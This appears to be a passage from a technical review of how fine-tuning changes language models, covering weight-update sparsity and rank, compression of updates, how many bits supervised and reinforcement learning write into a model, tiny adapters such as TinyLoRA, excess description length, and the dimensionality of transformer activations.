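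Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored bf16 value stayed identical. By this count, RL left 36–92% of the weights unchanged and SFT 0.6–18.8%. Most of this sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, which makes each step larger. In Altaf's runs, 77–98% of the weights never changed when they were kept only in bf16, compared with at most 0.001% when 32-bit weights were used. A weight counted as unchanged has therefore usually changed too little for the format to record.

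Rounding can also raise the measured rank. It adds a small error to each entry, and a matrix of such errors normally has full rank, even when the original update has low rank. Altaf found that these errors may account for much of the threshold count in two released OLMo 2 updates, one from DPO and one from RL. Rounding may therefore have contributed to both of Mukherjee and colleagues' findings, the unchanged weights and the nearly full rank.

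The size of the subnetwork also depends on how far a weight must move to count as changed. Mukherjee and colleagues used a threshold of 0.00001. For one of their models, lowering the threshold to 0.00000001 reduces the unchanged share from 81% to 52%. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, required a larger movement, at least 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in the same matrix. No weight moved that far in either of two RL runs. Verma concludes that the update is "a diffuse field of tiny shifts" and that there is no separate subnetwork.

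The figure of 5–30% is meaningless without its threshold, as the objection says, but changes too small to cross the stricter threshold can still matter. In one of Verma's two runs, a 14-billion-parameter model's score on a hard mathematics test fell from 0.458 to 0.222, although no weight changed enough to cross that threshold. A layer adds up thousands of weighted inputs, so thousands of tiny changes that push in the same direction can have a large effect.

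### Supervised, preference and reinforcement updates

Updates from different kinds of training differ more clearly in size than in rank. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured the size of released updates relative to the length of the full weight vector. SFT moved the weights by about 15%, while DPO and RL moved them by roughly 0.01–0.15%. SFT changed the model's predictions about 5 times as much as a random weight change of the same size, RL about 400 to 1,500 times as much, and DPO about 400 to 23,000 times as much. Some of this gap is due to the difference in update size. In controlled runs with the standard losses, the effects of both SFT and DPO relative to a random change shrank as the weights moved further. At equal distances, DPO's relative effect was only two to four times that of SFT.

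Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, also found that RL and SFT updates differ in shape. They trained rank-16 adapters for eight models on mathematics problems. The energy became more concentrated under RL at every learning rate, but spread out under SFT at moderate learning rates, which also worked best. To find the cause, they changed SFT into RL one step at a time. Training on the model's own correct answers still spread the energy. It became concentrated once they subtracted the average reward for the same question from each answer's reward, as their RL method does. They think this subtraction cancels much of what all answers to a question have in common, along with much of the noise that would otherwise spread the energy.

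Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, followed 12 series of models through SFT, preference training and RL and found that the singular values of the weights themselves barely changed at any stage. They then divided each update into a part that strengthens or weakens the pretrained matrix's existing input–output pairs and a part that makes new connections. When they left out the first part, scores on mathematics tests stayed within 4.3 points of the fully trained model's in 24 of 25 cases. They saw no clear difference between training algorithms, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found that SFT distorts the singular values more than RL does.

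However, stable singular values don't show that fine-tuning was superficial. Altaf added random updates of the same size as real ones, and the effective rank of the weights stayed almost unchanged. Yet one of these updates cut a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 60% to 5%.

### How much of an update can we throw away?

Even if training produces an update of nearly full rank, a small part of it may be enough to nearly match the trained model's accuracy. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the strongest singular direction of each matrix's update after RL and scaled it up to the norm of the whole update. The resulting models reached 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy on average. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that adding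 further directions makes almost no difference. Updates from SFT needed many more directions.

The 99% is a ratio of accuracies, so it overstates how much of the improvement the rank-1 model keeps. If RL raises accuracy from 50% to 70%, a model at 99% of the final accuracy scores 69.3% and has kept 96.5% of the gain. The rank-1 model also uses a new update, made by scaling the strongest direction of the original update to the length of the full one. If that direction holds 4% of the energy, the scaling makes it five times as strong as it was after training.

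A low rank can also be enough to represent a finished update but not enough to train it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, split trained adapters into their 16 strongest directions and the rest. The strongest directions produced nearly all of the visible change in behavior, and the rest did little by themselves. But when they restricted training to the strongest directions from the start, the model didn't reach the full result, especially on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

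Another way to shrink an update is to keep its rank and lower its precision. *BitDelta* (2024) replaces each entry of an update with its sign, multiplied by one number shared across the whole matrix. The entries 0.003, −0.001, 0.002 and −0.002 become 0.002, −0.002, 0.002 and −0.002. This takes one bit per weight, plus the shared number. A short round of further training then adjusts that number. If the entries follow a bell curve, even the best shared number loses 36% of the update's energy, yet models with up to 70 billion parameters performed almost as well as before compression. *Delta-CoMe* (Ping and colleagues, 2024) also uses about one bit per weight on average, but gives more bits to the strong singular directions and fewer to the weak ones.

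We can also delete most of the entries. A method called DARE keeps each entry with probability *p* and divides the survivors by *p*, so that the update stays the same on average. Shiromani derived how much this disturbs the model's predictions, relative to the change that the update itself makes:

(1 − *p*) / (*p* · *s*),

where *s* is the ratio between the update's effect and the effect of the same update with random signs. For released DPO updates, *s* is typically about 1,700, so deleting 90% of the entries should cause a disturbance of only 0.5%. For the SFT updates, *s* is about 3, and the same deletion should do nearly three times as much as the update itself. Where DARE works, the formula was accurate to within about a factor of two.

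This happens because random errors in many entries largely cancel, while coordinated changes add up. It also helps explain why one bit per weight can be enough, since *BitDelta* keeps the sign of every change.

### Why training doesn't choose the low-rank update

Suppose fine-tuning has to make a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix give new outputs for ten inputs, none of which is a combination of the others. An update of rank 10 can always do this. Adding any matrix that outputs zero for all ten inputs gives another update that works just as well. These matrices form a space with 990 × 1,000 = 990,000 dimensions, and almost all the updates produced this way have full rank.

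Plain gradient descent on these ten inputs would still find a low-rank update. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is a rank-1 matrix built from that token's input, so ten fixed inputs can never produce a rank above 10. Real fine-tuning uses many thousands of tokens, each of which adds its own rank-1 piece. The usual optimizer, Adam, also divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's typical size, which can turn a low-rank gradient into a full-rank step. The loss doesn't penalize rank, so weak directions that do no harm can stay in the update. LoRA prevents them by capping the rank in advance. This often has little effect on performance, though the results of Biderman and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues show that it sometimes makes performance worse.

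The intrinsic dimension gives a rough idea of how many different updates would work. In three-dimensional space, a random plane almost always crosses a given line, but a random line almost always misses it. In general, a random slice with *d* dimensions can be expected to meet a set of solutions only if that set has at least *D* − *d* dimensions, where *D* is the number of weights. If 200 dimensions are enough for RoBERTa, the set of good weight settings has only about 200 fewer dimensions than the full weight space, which has hundreds of millions. This is an idealization, because regions of low loss have thickness, which makes them easier for a slice to hit. The estimate also applies to only one task, at a tolerance of 10%.

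Separate training runs end up with different updates. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared two models that had learned mathematics through RL and found their updates nearly perpendicular in every layer. It concludes that the two runs strengthened different circuits for the same task. But if most of each update is a random tail, two updates could look perpendicular even if the small part that matters were the same in both.

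Blocking part of the update during training is more informative. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) selected six of the directions in weight space to which a small model's outputs were most sensitive before RL. RL then raised the model's accuracy on mathematics problems by 26.4 points. The part of the update along those six directions raised it by 15.7 points on its own, mostly by making the model reason at greater length, which its prompt had discouraged. When they repeated the training with all six directions blocked, accuracy still rose by 15.6 points, so much of the improvement was possible without them.

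Updates that perform equally well on one test can perform differently on another. In one of Lin and colleagues' runs, the part of the update along the six directions and the part perpendicular to them each raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 4 points. On school mathematics problems that required a fixed answer format, the first part cut accuracy nearly in half, while the second raised it by 6.9 points.

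## How many bits does fine-tuning write into a model?

A weight update can have nearly full rank and still contain little information, because much of it may be noise from training. We can put an upper bound on the information by estimating how much the training signal could have supplied. In supervised fine-tuning, every token of an example answer can supply information, but in reinforcement learning the signal is often only whether a program marked the model's answer right or wrong.

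### What the training signal can supply

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines compared how much information a model can get from example answers and from right-or-wrong rewards. Language models usually have a loss of around 1 bit per token on their training data, so an example answer of 1,000 tokens supplies up to about 1,000 bits. A right-or-wrong reward supplies at most 1 bit for the whole answer, and less if the outcome is predictable. It supplies 0.47 bits on average if the model gets 90% of its answers right, and none if the model always fails.

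The limit follows from the way policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of RL for language models, calculate an update. Each answer contributes

(direction that makes the answer more likely) × (advantage),

where the advantage is a number that measures how much better than expected the reward was. The direction depends only on the model and the answer, and would be the same if the answer were wrong. Everything the update reveals about which answers earn a reward is therefore in the advantage, and a number with *B* possible values carries at most log₂ *B* bits.

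In one experiment, Schulman and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers to each. At 1 bit per answer, the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters, so it has plenty of room even if each parameter stores only a fraction of a bit. Rank-1 adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning. In supervised training on larger datasets, low-rank adapters eventually fell behind full fine-tuning, and this happened later at higher ranks. Their loss kept falling, but more slowly.

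The same count gives 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose RL training used 5.3 million answers. A supervised dataset of about 5,300 answers with 1,000 tokens each could supply as many bits.

These figures are upper limits, and they don't cover everything that ends up in the weights. An RL update also depends on the wording of the problems and the random choices the model made while answering, so it can carry traces of both. But someone who already had the base model, the problems, the training program and the random seed could regenerate the answers, and would need only the rewards to rebuild the fine-tuned model. The rewards for the 320,000 answers would take up at most 40 kilobytes. The supervised figure allows for memorising the whole dataset, and learning only its general patterns should take fewer bits. Schulman and colleagues limit their claim to policy gradients.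 An RL method that trains a model to predict its surroundings could learn much more from each attempt.

### What an adapter can hold

Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured the storage directly in *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?* They trained LoRA adapters on small frozen transformers to memorise the same kind of 704-bit random strings used in the experiments on whole networks. Their later revision, retitled *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, changed some of the results.

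In the revised version, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. A rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters, so at 2 to 3 bits each it could hold 10 to 15 megabytes, more than the text in many fine-tuning datasets. The measured figures are lower bounds, because most runs stopped after 16,000 steps. In the first version, training for 40,000 steps raised the results by 10–24%.

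An adapter's placement matters as well as its size. The first version found that, with about 37,000 parameters each, adapters attached only to attention stored 1.30 bits per parameter, while those attached only to the MLPs stored 2.43. Thinking Machines found a similar difference in ordinary fine-tuning, where MLP adapters with 240 million parameters learned better than attention adapters with 250 million. A trained adapter lost only about 1% of what it had memorised when it was rounded to bf16.

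In the revised version of their paper, Tan and colleagues found that an adapter stored about as much on a frozen network with random weights as on a pretrained one when they also trained a factor that scales the network's outputs. Training this factor raised storage on the random network from 0.71 to 3.23 bits per parameter. Without it, the same adapter had memorised 98% of its data on a network pretrained on Wikipedia text but only 29% on the random network, although full fine-tuning of the random network reached 99%. The new result undermines their earlier explanation that an adapter can only use directions the base model already supports.

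The scale probably matters because an untrained network gives all tokens similar scores, and an adapter may be unable to push them far apart through a frozen output matrix. With 2,048 possible tokens, a score 3 points above all the others still gives a token a probability of only about 1%. Encoding that token then takes 6.7 bits instead of 11, so the measurement counts at most 4.3 bits as stored, even if the adapter has reliably identified the right token. The frozen output matrix therefore made the adapter's capacity look smaller than it was. An adapter doesn't need a pretrained network to store noise, though pretraining may still help it learn useful tasks.

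Tan and colleagues also hid random secrets in a collection of documents and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on it. Raising the adapter's rank from 4 to 16 quadrupled its parameters but hardly changed how many bits it stored or how easy the secrets were to extract. Raising the rank from 16 to 64 increased the stored bits by half, and at rank 64 the model ranked the most repeated secrets first among 10,000 candidates. This suggests that leakage follows the amount of information stored rather than the adapter's size, although the comparison covers only a few adapters.

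### Supervised training and reinforcement learning at equal accuracy

If rewards supply so little information, a model trained with RL should store less about its individual training examples than one trained with supervision. Tan and colleagues tested this by training rank-4 adapters for the instruction-tuned version of the same model on simple tasks such as three-digit arithmetic. They used GRPO, an RL method that scores each answer against the average score for answers to the same question.

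One way to estimate how much fine-tuning writes into a model is to measure how many fewer bits are needed to encode the correct answers to the training questions afterward. Subtracting the saving on an equal number of new questions removes what the model learned about the task in general. In the revised results of a study that used this method, supervised training stored about 193 bits of example-specific information and reinforcement learning with GRPO stored about 57, at equal accuracy. Both amounts are tiny compared with what the adapters could hold.

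The first version had estimated the information stored by GRPO at slightly below zero and concluded that GRPO wrote essentially nothing. But an adapter can't store a negative amount of information, so that measurement must have been off by at least a few dozen bits. The difference between the methods remains in the revised version. The first version also found that supervised training kept storing details after this had stopped helping much. Between 300 and 800 steps, the example-specific information nearly tripled while accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

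The gap was much larger for facts that the model couldn't work out. Tan and colleagues added records whose answers were random eight-digit codes. After supervised training, the model ranked the repeated codes first among 10,000 candidates, but after GRPO it ranked them no better than chance. A model that guesses at random finds an eight-digit code about once in 100 million tries, so GRPO almost never has a correct answer to reinforce. GRPO also didn't store two-digit codes, which the model could occasionally guess, even though the model reached 90% accuracy on the task. These results come from a small model and short training runs, so they don't show that RL can never store a fact. RL could reinforce a fact that the model often guesses correctly.

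### Thirteen numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, looked for the smallest adapter that still works. A rank-1 LoRA adapter still trains two vectors for every weight matrix. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the vectors from the model itself. For each weight matrix *W*, it uses

*W*′ = *W* + *U* *Σ* (*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *vᵤPᵤ*) *V*ᵀ,

where *U*, *Σ* and *V* contain the strongest singular directions and singular values of *W*. Each *Pᵢ* is a small random matrix that never changes. Training adjusts only the numbers *v*₁ to *vᵤ*, and many weight matrices can share them. In the main experiments, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues kept two singular directions per matrix, so each *Pᵢ* had only four entries.

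An update of 13 shared numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Anyone with the original model and the random seed can use these numbers to rebuild the fine-tuned model. After GRPO training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 91% of the test problems with 13 trained numbers and 95% with 120. Supervised training reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

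The paper gives two scores for the untrained model against which to judge the 91%. The text gives 76%, which makes the gain 15 points. A table from a second experiment, with harder training problems, lists the same model at 88.2%, and training 13 numbers raises that to 91.8%, a gain of only 3.6 points. The table lists 76.0% as the score of the smaller 3-billion-parameter model, so the text may have used the wrong model's score. Or the two experiments may have tested the model differently, since the table takes its untrained scores from another study. If 88.2% is also the right baseline for the first experiment, supervised training with 13 numbers made the model worse.

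The harder tests are better evidence that the tiny update had a substantial effect. The table below gives the percentage of problems solved. Its last column is the average over six mathematics tests, including the three shown.

| Model | Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
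| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | all | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | none | 76.0 | 55.0 | 2.1 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16 | 80.9 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | all | 87.0 | 69.0 | 15.0 | 48.0 |

Training 13 parameters gave the 7B model, on average, about two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Training 16 parameters gave the 3B model less than a third. Across the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of the fully fine-tuned model's performance. The scores before fine-tuning and after full fine-tuning come from the other study, so differences in testing could account for part of these gains.

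The result also depends on the model family. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They tested the models only on mathematics.

### Selecting what is already there

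An update of 208 bits is too small to teach a model much mathematics. It could store about 19 of the random tokens that the adapters in the other study had to memorise, so nearly everything the model needs to solve the problems must come from its frozen weights. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and training only changes its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. A prompt can have a similar effect, and 208 bits is enough to specify a prompt of about 12 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000.

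*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* also reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. Because the parameters were chosen at random, the effect doesn't depend on TinyLoRA's use of the strongest singular directions.

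Still, it isn't obvious what "already has the ability" means. Changing one character can make a program that sorts a list in ascending order sort it in descending order. The original program never produced a descending list, though it contained almost everything needed to do so. Similarly, a short update shows that the base model needs only a small change to produce the new behavior, but not that it ever behaved that way or that a prompt would have been enough.

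The size of that step also depends on earlier training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance on it, where the program may call the model. Reaching strong performance with a model that had only been pretrained often took a program of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, less than a kilobyte could be enough. These figures are upper limits, like other code lengths, but Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues' results show the same pattern. Training 196 numbers gave the instruction-tuned 7B model 87% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, but gave Qwen2.5-7B-Math, which has no instruction tuning, only 29%. The 26-byte update therefore came after a much larger one that had already made the model good at following instructions.

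### Telling elicitation from teaching

Fine-tuning elicits an ability if the model already had it in some form, and teaches it if the model has to learn something new. The difference matters for safety testing, because someone with little data or money might unlock a dangerous ability that a model already has but doesn't show. Test scores don't distinguish the two cases, since both can go from the same poor score to the same good one.

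Donoway, Joren and colleagues propose a measure for this in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. The excess description length (EDL) is the length of the prequential code minus what the final model would need for the same number of new examples:

EDL = Σᵢ (loss on example *i* before training on it) − *n* · (final loss on new examples),

where *n* is the number of training examples. Suppose two models answer questions with four options, and both start by guessing, at 2 bits per answer, and finish at 0.1 bits. The first model works out what to do after five examples, so its EDL is 5 × 1.9 = 9.5 bits. The second model's loss falls in a straight line over 10,000 examples. Its average excess is 0.95 bits, so its EDL is 9,500 bits. The two models end up equally good, but the second had to absorb a thousand times as much.

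EDL counts only information that helps with new examples, so random labels have an EDL of about zero even if the network memorises them all. Each new coin-toss label takes 1 bit to encode when it arrives, because the earlier ones don't help predict it. After training, the network still needs at least 1 bit for each new label, so the two terms cancel. EDL can also go below zero, because a network that has memorised random labels often becomes overconfident about new ones. An adapter can therefore store hundreds of thousands of bits of random strings and still have an EDL of zero or less.

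Donoway and colleagues also argue that one yes/no label can supply many bits, because it can rule out many hypotheses about the task at once. A surprising label can do this, but on average a yes/no label can't supply more than 1 bit. If 1,024 rules are equally likely and only one predicts "yes" for a certain question, the answer "yes" identifies the rule and supplies 10 bits, but that answer comes up only once in 1,024 cases. Their stronger statement, that a label with little entropy can share more information with the hypothesis than the label's entropy, contradicts a basic rule of information theory. A single worked example of many tokens can supply more than 1 bit on average, so the mistake doesn't affect the observation that one example can be enough to elicit an ability.

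Learning the answer format can also distort the measure. A model may already be able to answer correctly but lose many bits at first because it doesn't write "The answer is" before the answer. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the tokens of the answer itself.

*Bits That Count* (2026) tested EDL on several families of models and found that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to produce much of a model's best performance. Each further example added less information than the one before during elicitation, but during teaching the amount per example could rise at first, which makes sense if a model has to learn several pieces before it can combine them. The researchers also turned a teaching task into an elicitation task by first teaching a model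 multiplication in a different notation, after which learning the original task took about 10 to 100 times less information.

Donoway and colleagues also found that adapters start to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable parameter for elicitation, and at more than 1 bit for teaching. The lower threshold can't be a limit on storage, because adapters can memorise 2 or more bits of noise per parameter. They have not determined its cause. EDL also depends on the training procedure, and so far they have worked it out only for supervised fine-tuning.

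### Small updates and guarantees for new problems

The generalization bounds for whole networks have a counterpart for updates. For someone who has the base model, only the description length of the update counts, and the billions of frozen weights add nothing. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used this to prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*,

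accuracy on new problems ≥ training accuracy − (1 + 1/√*k*) · √((*C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C* + ln(2/*δ*)) / (2*m*)),

where *C* is the compressed size of the update in bits, *m* is the number of training problems and *k* is the number of answers sampled for each. The factor with *k* covers the randomness of the model's answers. For an update of 7,000 bits, 450,000 problems and 64 answers to each, the guarantee is about 8 percentage points below the training accuracy. For 3 million parameters at 2.3 bits each, the subtracted term would be above 2, and the bound would say nothing.

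To get such a small update, Zhu, Alur and Kang first trained a rank-64 adapter for a 4-billion-parameter model with ordinary RL. They then used this model as a teacher for a TinyLoRA version, the student. The student wrote its own answers and was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. Finally, they rounded each of the student's trained numbers to one of five values. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the base model's accuracy in four areas, including mathematics and programming, and within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy.

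The teacher's feedback covers every token, yet it produced better tiny adapters than direct RL did. This also casts doubt on one explanation for TinyLoRA's weak supervised results. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that in supervised training the model has to absorb too many irrelevant details, while a reward gives a sparse, clean signal. It may matter more that the student learned from its own answers rather than from answers produced elsewhere.

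The guarantee applies only to new problems of the same kind as the training problems. It also requires the training problems to be independent of the base model, which may not be true if the model's pretraining data included public problems. It covers anything that raises the score, including a better answer format. In the general-knowledge tests, for example, an answer counted only if the model put it in a specified box.

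### Few bits, large changes

The number of bits that fine-tuning writes into a model doesn't measure how much the model's behavior changes. A thousand random eight-digit codes contain about 26,600 bits, but a model can learn them while changing its answers to only a thousand questions. If a model can already write in both English and French, and a number in its weights determines which one it uses, one bit is enough to change the language of every answer.

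## How many dimensions do a transformer's activations occupy?

A layer can pass information to later layers only through the residual stream, which in Llama 3.1 8B is a vector of 4,096 numbers at each token position. If ordinary text made this vector vary in only 400 dimensions, the others might be free to carry something else, even if the model needed all its weights. Of the two common ways to count the occupied dimensions, one typically gives tens for models of this size and the other gives thousands.

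### Directions of variance

The linear method takes the stream's vectors at one layer for many tokens and subtracts their average. It then finds the direction along which they vary most, the perpendicular direction along which they vary most after that, and so on. These directions are the principal components. The participation ratio, used earlier for the weight updates, is here the square of the sum of the components' variances, divided by the sum of the squared variances. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that it equals the full width if every direction has the same variance, and 1 if a single direction has all of it.

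Suppose the activations have 100 dimensions, one with a variance of 100 and 99 with a variance of 1. The participation ratio is 199² / (100² + 99), or about 3.9. Yet each of the 99 low-variance dimensions may carry a signal that the next layer can use by giving it a large weight.

The entropy effective rank is less sensitive to the strongest direction, but it has two versions. In this example, it is about 20 when calculated from the variances and about 88 when calculated from the singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. Both versions have the same name, so percentages from different papers are often not comparable.

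Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, used the version of effective rank that gives 88. They collected 10 million vectors each from the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output at the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The effective rank was around 90% of the width for the stream and the MLP output, but only about 60% for the attention output. Each attention head can write only to a small subspace, and in a standard transformer the dimensions of these subspaces add up to exactly the width of the stream. Any overlap between heads therefore leaves some directions that attention can't write to, though the MLPs write to nearly all of them.

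Wang and colleagues also tested how many directions the model needs. They kept only the strongest components of the vectors at this layer and compared the increase in loss with the increase from setting the vectors to zero. Avoiding 99% of the increase from zeroing required keeping 39.1% of the dimensions for the attention output, but 96.9% for the residual stream. Even the remaining 1% can matter. If zeroing the stream raised the loss from 2 nats to 11, the remaining 1% would be 0.09 nats per token, over six times the improvement that Cheng, Tian and colleagues counted as a clear gain in their lookup-table experiment.

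The result varies between models and kinds of text. In Qwen3-4B, the stream had an effective rank of 990, lower than the attention output's 1,122. In Qwen3-8B, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions, the stream's effective rank was 2,000 on computer code and 3,140 on Chinese text. Directions that seem unused on one kind of text may therefore be used on another.

### A few enormous activations

Wang and colleagues left out extremely long vectors because a few of them can dominate any variance-based count of dimensions. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few activations can be 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in two of the residual stream's dimensions, at the first token and at the first period or line break. A common definition, which *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) repeats, requires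 a value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median.

One such token can strongly distort the count. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves that the energy of the strongest direction is at least the squared length of that token's vector. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and the first token's vector has length 1,000 while the others have length 1. The strongest direction then holds at least 99.9% of the total energy, and the participation ratio (calculated without subtracting the average) is at most about 1.002. This is true even if the other 999 vectors fill hundreds of dimensions.

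They found the same pattern in real models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. In the middle layers, the first token's vector becomes enormous and the entropy of the spectrum collapses. To test the cause, they deleted what the first MLP of Llama 3 8B adds to that token, and the entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The paper gives these values in bits, but its charts show a normalized entropy, which runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, 0.5 means many more dimensions than 0.5 bits would, which is an effective rank of only 1.4.

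Massive activations take up very few dimensions, but they are essential to most models. An attention head's weights on earlier tokens must add up to 1, even when the head has nothing useful to contribute. In that case, many heads put most of their weight on the first token, whose contribution is close to zero. Researchers call this an attention sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that removing the sink completely always made performance worse, although moderately weakening it helped. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), massive activations don't form if the architecture has adjustable constants that serve the same purpose.

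A low count can also have other causes. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) found that one dimension holds 32% of the stream's variance in Llama 3.1, but that this outlier is absent at the position where the model determines its response to a request. The participation ratio there was 10.2, and rescaling every dimension to the same variance raised it only to 14.2. These ratios describe variation across one set of prompts at one position, and other prompts could bring in other dimensions.

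Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, compared eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In all eight, the participation ratio dipped in the middle layers, and in the Qwen models it also peaked in the early layers. Models that spread their variance over fewer dimensions tended, if anything, to do better on benchmarks, but with only eight models most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

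### Curved surfaces

A coiled spring extends in three directions, but one number is enough to locate any point along its wire. The wire's intrinsic dimension is therefore 1, although a linear measure can give a value as high as 3. Nonlinear methods estimate the intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighboring points.

The most common one, TwoNN, uses the distances *r*₁ and *r*₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. If the points lie evenly on a surface of dimension *d*, the number within a distance *r* grows as *r*^*d*. The nearest neighbor is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball that reaches to the second-nearest, so (*r*₁/*r*₂)^*d* takes every value between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The average of ln(*r*₂/*r*₁) is then 1/*d*, which gives the estimate

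*d* ≈ *N* / Σᵢ ln(*r*₂/*r*₁)

for *N* points. On a flat sheet, the second neighbor is typically about 65% farther away than the first. In 20 dimensions, it is only about 5% farther away. A variant called GRIDE compares more distant neighbors, such as the 64th and the 128th, which makes the estimate less sensitive to noise.

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, applied TwoNN to transformers trained on proteins and images. In three protein models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters, the estimated dimension peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 in the first third of the layers. It then fell to between 5 and 7 for most of the remaining layers and rose again at the end. These low values were about the same in all three, although the models' widths ranged from 480 to 2,560. In the image models, it peaked at 25, 28 and 32, then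 fell to about 22. The layers just after the peak were the best at grouping related proteins with each other and images with others of the same class.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found a similar peak in the intrinsic dimension of the last token's vector in 20-token passages. They tested five language models with about 7 billion parameters. The intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten, compared with a width of 4,096. The peak ran from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20 in four of the models, and from layer 17 to 23 in the fifth. The dimension stayed low when the words were in random order, and untrained models had no peak. Small classifiers trained to identify syntax and meaning from the vectors reached about their best accuracy within the peak. The peak therefore seems to come from the processing of language.

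More recent estimates are similar. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a peak of 19 to 22 dimensions, or 1–3% of the width, for six models with widths from 768 to 2,048. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports 20 to 25 dimensions for the path activations take while a model reasons, regardless of subject or model size.

The other 97% of the dimensions may still be in use, because intrinsic dimension does not measure how many dimensions a set of points spans. A thousand separate points, each on its own axis, have an intrinsic dimension of zero but span a thousand dimensions, and a later layer may need every one to tell the points apart. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, point out that texts can produce only separate points in a language model because its vocabulary is finite, so the true intrinsic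 dimension is zero at every layer.

They also prove that the usual estimates can't be tracking the true dimension. The layers of most networks can stretch distances only by a limited factor, so they can't raise the dimension of a surface, yet the estimates rise in the early layers. The estimates are also far too low when the true dimension is high. However, the theorem concerns ever smaller neighborhoods, while real estimates use a finite number of points. A narrow ribbon has two dimensions but looks like a line from a distance, and a layer that widens it makes it look like a surface. The rise in the estimates can therefore reflect a real change in shape. Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates rise and fall much as the entropy of the variances does.

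The choice of text can even reverse a comparison. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared the intrinsic dimension of nouns and prepositions in Qwen3-8B. Nouns had the higher dimension in ordinary text, but prepositions did in a sample of 25 words of each kind with 400 examples per word. With that many examples, nearly all of a point's 128 nearest neighbors are the same word in other contexts, so the estimate measures how context changes a word's activations. With few examples per word, the neighbors are different words, and the estimate measures the variety of the vocabulary.

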